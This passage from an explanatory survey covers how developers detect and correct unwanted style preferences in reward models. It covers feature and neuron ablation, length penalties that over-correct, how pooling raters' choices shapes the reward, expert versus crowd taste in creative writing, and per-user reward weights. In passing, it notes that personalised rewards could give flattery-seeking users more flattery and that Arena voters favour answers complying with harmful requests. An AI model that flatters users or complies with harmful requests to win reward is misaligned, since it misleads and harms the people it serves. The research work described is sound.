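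*SteerRM* makes a narrower edit, using the features found by sparse autoencoders. The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero during scoring. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench for six reward models:

| RM-Bench pairs | Before | After |
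|---|---|---|
| Easy (the better answer has the richer style) | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal (both answers have the same style) | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard (the worse answer has the richer style) | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard pairs but fell by 5.1 on easy ones. This should happen when a bonus for style shrinks, but it left overall accuracy only about 0.4 points higher. The gap between easy and hard pairs fell from 42 points to about 30, which is still large. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to length, which also varies in RM-Bench and was not targeted by the ten features.

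Features chosen for one reward model can damage another. Applying the features from a Skywork model to the Tulu reward model lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs and raised it from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard ones. Tulu did better when the worse answer had the richer style, so its preference for richer style had reversed. It also lost 10 points on normal pairs, where style could not help or hurt.

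Shinoda and colleagues intervened on individual neurons. They measured length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap with the prompt in 500 examples, and found the neurons whose activity was most closely correlated with each. During scoring, they fixed these neurons at their median activity to estimate what the rewards would be if the answers did not differ in these five respects.

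With this change, FsfairX scored the correct answer about autumn leaves 0.0625 above the false one. But the overall effects were small and mixed. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose by 1.9 points for one reward model and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX.

### Adjusting the reward, and correcting too much

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its score. If the reward has several components, they can drop the one responsible, as OpenAI did with the reward that favoured goblins, or give it less weight. Halving the weight halves the advantage of the unwanted style, so in the earlier example the habit would rise from 1% of answers to about 7% instead of 36%. But halving the weight also halves the reward for everything else the component encourages, such as playfulness.

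A common way to adjust for a length preference is to subtract a fixed amount of reward per character. Another is to estimate how reward changes with length across many answers and subtract the whole trend. The second method can easily remove too much, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

Suppose people ask how to take a medicine safely. The reward model gives 0.3 for each necessary fact and an unwanted 0.1 for every 50 words. If most answers contain one fact per 50 words, reward rises by 0.4 per 50 words, and a developer who subtracts the whole trend also removes the credit for facts:

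| Answer | Original reward | After subtracting 0.1 per 50 words | After subtracting 0.4 per 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts in 100 words | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The same two facts padded to 200 words | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Four facts in 200 words | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

The smaller correction removes the reward for padding but still rewards the fuller answer. With the larger correction, an answer that omits half the safety information scores as well as the complete answer. Counterfactual pairs help in choosing the size of the correction because they estimate the effect of padding separately from the effect of facts.

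Shinoda and colleagues tested a regression on length with FsfairX. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on easy pairs, while overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The reward model had gone from favouring the richer style to disfavouring it, which neither the hard-pair accuracy nor the overall accuracy would have shown on its own.

Over-correction can also carry over to the policy. Shinoda and colleagues used another reward model, GRM, to label data for training Gemma 2 9B. The trained policy's answers were 16% longer than the original model's. With a length penalty, they were 10% shorter than the original's, and exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. The neuron method avoided over-correction here, but mainly because it changed little. The policy's answers were still 14% longer than the original's.

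On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the length penalty raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 58.8% to 61.5% but lowered its unadjusted win rate from 57.2% to 50.0%.

All these repairs, except dropping or reweighting a component, require developers to identify the preference first. They need to know what it is to write counterfactual pairs, find the right direction or neurons, or choose what to subtract. Searches such as *RewardExplainer* can suggest candidates. Developers can strengthen the KL penalty or average several reward models without identifying a preference, but neither method can target a specific one, and averaging does not help if all the reward models share the preference.

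### Who decides that a taste is unwanted?

Someone also has to choose the target for a repair. One candidate is the developer's written specification. The developer is responsible for the product, and publishing the specification lets outsiders check whether a habit was intended. Developers can also use it to overrule preferences that few people would defend, such as Arena voters' preference for answers that comply with harmful requests. But no specification can cover every choice of word or layout. For example, the Nerdy prompt's instruction to use playful language does not determine whether the model should mention goblins.

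Another candidate is the majority of raters. Users have to read the answers, so if most of them like lists, a developer needs a good reason to remove them. But the minority may be large. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on everyday subjective requests, and none predicted more than 70% of people's choices. The researchers infer that opinion on such requests splits roughly 70 to 30. Some of the 30% may reflect inconsistent choices, so the minority with a settled taste could be smaller.

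*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the method of pooling many raters' comparisons affects the result, so the result is not a neutral "human preference". Ordinary reward models do not take a majority vote. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), fitting a Bradley-Terry model to unlimited comparisons approximates a Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives.

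This can favour a style that nobody ranks first. Suppose two equally large groups of raters value three styles as follows:

| Style | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Detailed | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If both groups choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium style beats the concise one in 40% of group 1's comparisons and 83% of group 2's, or 62% overall. It also beats the detailed style in 62% of comparisons overall. A reward model trained on the pooled choices scores the medium style 0.48 above the other two. If the three styles start out equally common and β is 0.05, over 99.9% of answers will be medium after training.

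If everyone has to receive the same style, the medium one is a sensible compromise, because either extreme would give half the raters a style they value at 0. But each group would value its own favourite 0.4 more than the medium style. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that an aggregated reward cannot distinguish agreement from an even split. Here, the concise and detailed styles receive the same pooled score, although every rater strongly prefers one of them.

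The choices also lose some information about how strongly people feel. The medium style leads by 0.6 in the average values, but the pooled choices imply a lead of only 0.48. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recovering the true average from how long raters take to choose. That would make the estimate of the average more accurate, but someone would still have to decide whether the average is the right target.

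### Experts, crowds and creative writing

The case for experts is strongest where quality depends on craft. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces a large dataset of creative judgements and uses the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's definition of a creative field. In such a field, experts such as editors and juries decide what is valuable instead of applying criteria fixed in advance.

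Experts and other readers can have very different preferences in writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 trained writers and three AI models imitate passages by 50 well-known authors. The same writers and 131 other people compared the imitations without knowing which were AI-generated, and no writer judged their own work. The experts preferred the human version in 82.7% of pairs, and the other readers in 44.0%. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on individual authors' books, both groups preferred the AI version, the experts in 62% of pairs and the others in 69%. The experts were therefore not simply opposed to AI writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate language that the experts had disliked.

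The other readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The experts paid more attention to voice, imagery and character. They also agreed with one another much more: their kappas for writing quality were 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the other readers. This agreement does not show that their taste is right, because nearly all of them had attended or were attending American graduate writing programmes and may have learned the same taste there. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) likewise finds that readers fall into two groups, largely according to expertise, and disputes that averaging their ratings gives an objective measure of literary quality.

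Experts don't always agree, either. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from many creative tasks. When seven experts rated the quality of arguments, their agreement was at most 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Standard reward models represent neither group's taste in writing well. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, excluding texts with errors and pairs with large differences in length. On average, four standard reward models agreed with trained annotators 52.7% of the time, and AI judges agreed with them 53.9% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. One reward model that reasons before it answers reached 81.8% on the English pairs, but two similar models scored only 57% and 63%.

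Training a reward model on a particular group's choices improves its predictions mainly for that group. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, treating each edited version as better than the original. Its average accuracy across five sets of writing comparisons was 74.3%, compared with 60.5% for a Skywork model that scored 93% on RewardBench. On the one set labelled by the public, its accuracy was 51.0%. *LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on Reddit readers' preferences. These models predicted other Reddit preferences 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best AI judge without this training. The public's taste is therefore also partly predictable, even if it differs from the experts'.

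A reward model trained on experts' edits can also pick up a new hidden preference. The model from Chakrabarty and colleagues scored 99.8% on pairs of human and AI texts, but a program that only detects AI writing scored 100%, so the model may have learned partly to reward text that does not sound like AI. It could also identify good writing, since professional writers ranked its choice from 20 AI-edited drafts above a random edit and the first draft.

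Using an AI judge to replace experts is riskier. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences, but that even leading models struggled to identify phrases that experts thought did not fit their context. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked small models which of two stories was more creative. The post-trained models all failed a basic competence check that their base versions passed, and some favoured one position when the text was scrambled.

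### Weights for each user

The remaining option is to let people have different rewards. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method called low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small number of shared scores v and gives each user their own weights:

reward for user n = wₙ₁ × v₁ + wₙ₂ × v₂ + … + wₙₖ × vₖ

Developers learn the shared scores once from a large dataset, then need only k weights for each new user. In the example with three styles, two shared scores would be enough, one for each group's taste, and everyone could receive their favourite style. A middle option is to give each group its own reward. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tested this with 60 simulated raters who liked concise, detailed or technical answers. The raters followed their group's taste 80% to 85% of the time, so the groups were probably easier to separate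 than real ones.

Personal weights have so far shown only a modest measured benefit for real users. When Movva and colleagues gave each rater a personal weight for lists, prediction improved by at most 1.1%. Personal weights could also make some problems worse, since a user who rewards flattery would receive more of it. They also do not remove a taste that all users share, because every user's weights will include it.
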